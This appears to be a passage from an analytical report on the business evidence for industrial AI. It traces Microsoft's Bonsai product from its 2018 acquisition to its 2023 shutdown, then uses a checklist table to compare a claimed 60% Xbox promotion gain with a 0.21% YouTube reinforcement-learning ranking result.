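In 2018, Microsoft bought Bonsai, a company that made AI tools for industrial machines. Bonsai's product let engineers without AI training break a control problem into parts and train a policy, which Microsoft called a "brain". Microsoft released a public preview in 2020 and promoted its use by SCG, a Thai chemicals producer. An SCG engineer said the project "wasn't just buying a solution" because the company's own staff had written code for it, so renting the product didn't remove the labour cost. Microsoft's *Autonomous Systems* also lists a December 2020 Microsoft story about PepsiCo using Bonsai to make better Cheetos.

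In October 2022 Microsoft formed a team of about 100 people, most of them from Bonsai, to work on the "industrial metaverse", its name for digital models of factories and machines. Four months later it laid off the team, reportedly including Bonsai's co-founders, Mark Hammond and Keen Browne (Blockworks, *Microsoft Culls Metaverse Team It Created 4 Months Ago*, 2023). Microsoft said customers would see no change in their support. *Microsoft Lays Off Core Metaverse Team* (Mackie, 2023) described Bonsai as a working platform that could, for example, correct a chemical process before it overheated.

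By late October 2023 Microsoft had shelved Bonsai and AirSim, a flight simulator for industrial uses, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft abruptly axes Metaverse project, triggers staff layoffs* (2023). Microsoft's public statement was about AirSim, and expressed pride in its effect on customers and a commitment to other AI projects. Greener (2023), in *Microsoft Shuts Down Industrial Metaverse AI Projects*, linked both closures to Microsoft's growing partnership with OpenAI. That is a journalist's interpretation, and Microsoft doesn't appear to have explained why it closed Bonsai.

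A vendor may close a product that benefits every customer because the product doesn't earn enough to justify its own team, so the closures don't prove that the technology failed. But they do show that a customer story from 2020 is poor evidence of value in 2026. Systems that companies built for themselves have often lasted longer, perhaps because the company that pays for the upkeep also receives the gain.

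### A checklist for two claims

Seven questions cover most of what success reports leave out. The table applies them to Microsoft's 60% gain on Xbox and to the 0.21% gain in Wu and colleagues' first YouTube result, which was published at RecSys, a peer-reviewed conference on recommender systems.

| Question | Xbox, +60% | YouTube, +0.21% |
|---|---|---|
| What did the system decide? | Promotions in two slots | The order of recommended videos |
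| What was the rival? | Random choice | A formula tuned by automated search |
| What else changed? | Any use of customer data at all | The ranking formula, its inputs and its goal |
| How long was the test, and how precise? | Two weeks, no margin of error | About a week, 95% interval of 0.04% to 0.38% |
| Did it measure money? | No, clicks | No, user satisfaction |
| What did it cost? | Not stated | Not stated, though the network is small |
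| Is it still in use? | Unknown, and the commercial service has closed | Google launched it and extended it to two more parts of YouTube |

The baseline is enough to rule out the Xbox figure as evidence of financial value. A company considering the product would need to know whether it beats the single best promotion, and how much it adds to sales compared with that promotion.

The YouTube figure is about 300 times smaller and much more credible. The comparison was with a tuned production system, and Google extended the new ranking, which makes a chance result less likely. But the figure doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because Google changed the formula, inputs and goal at the same time.
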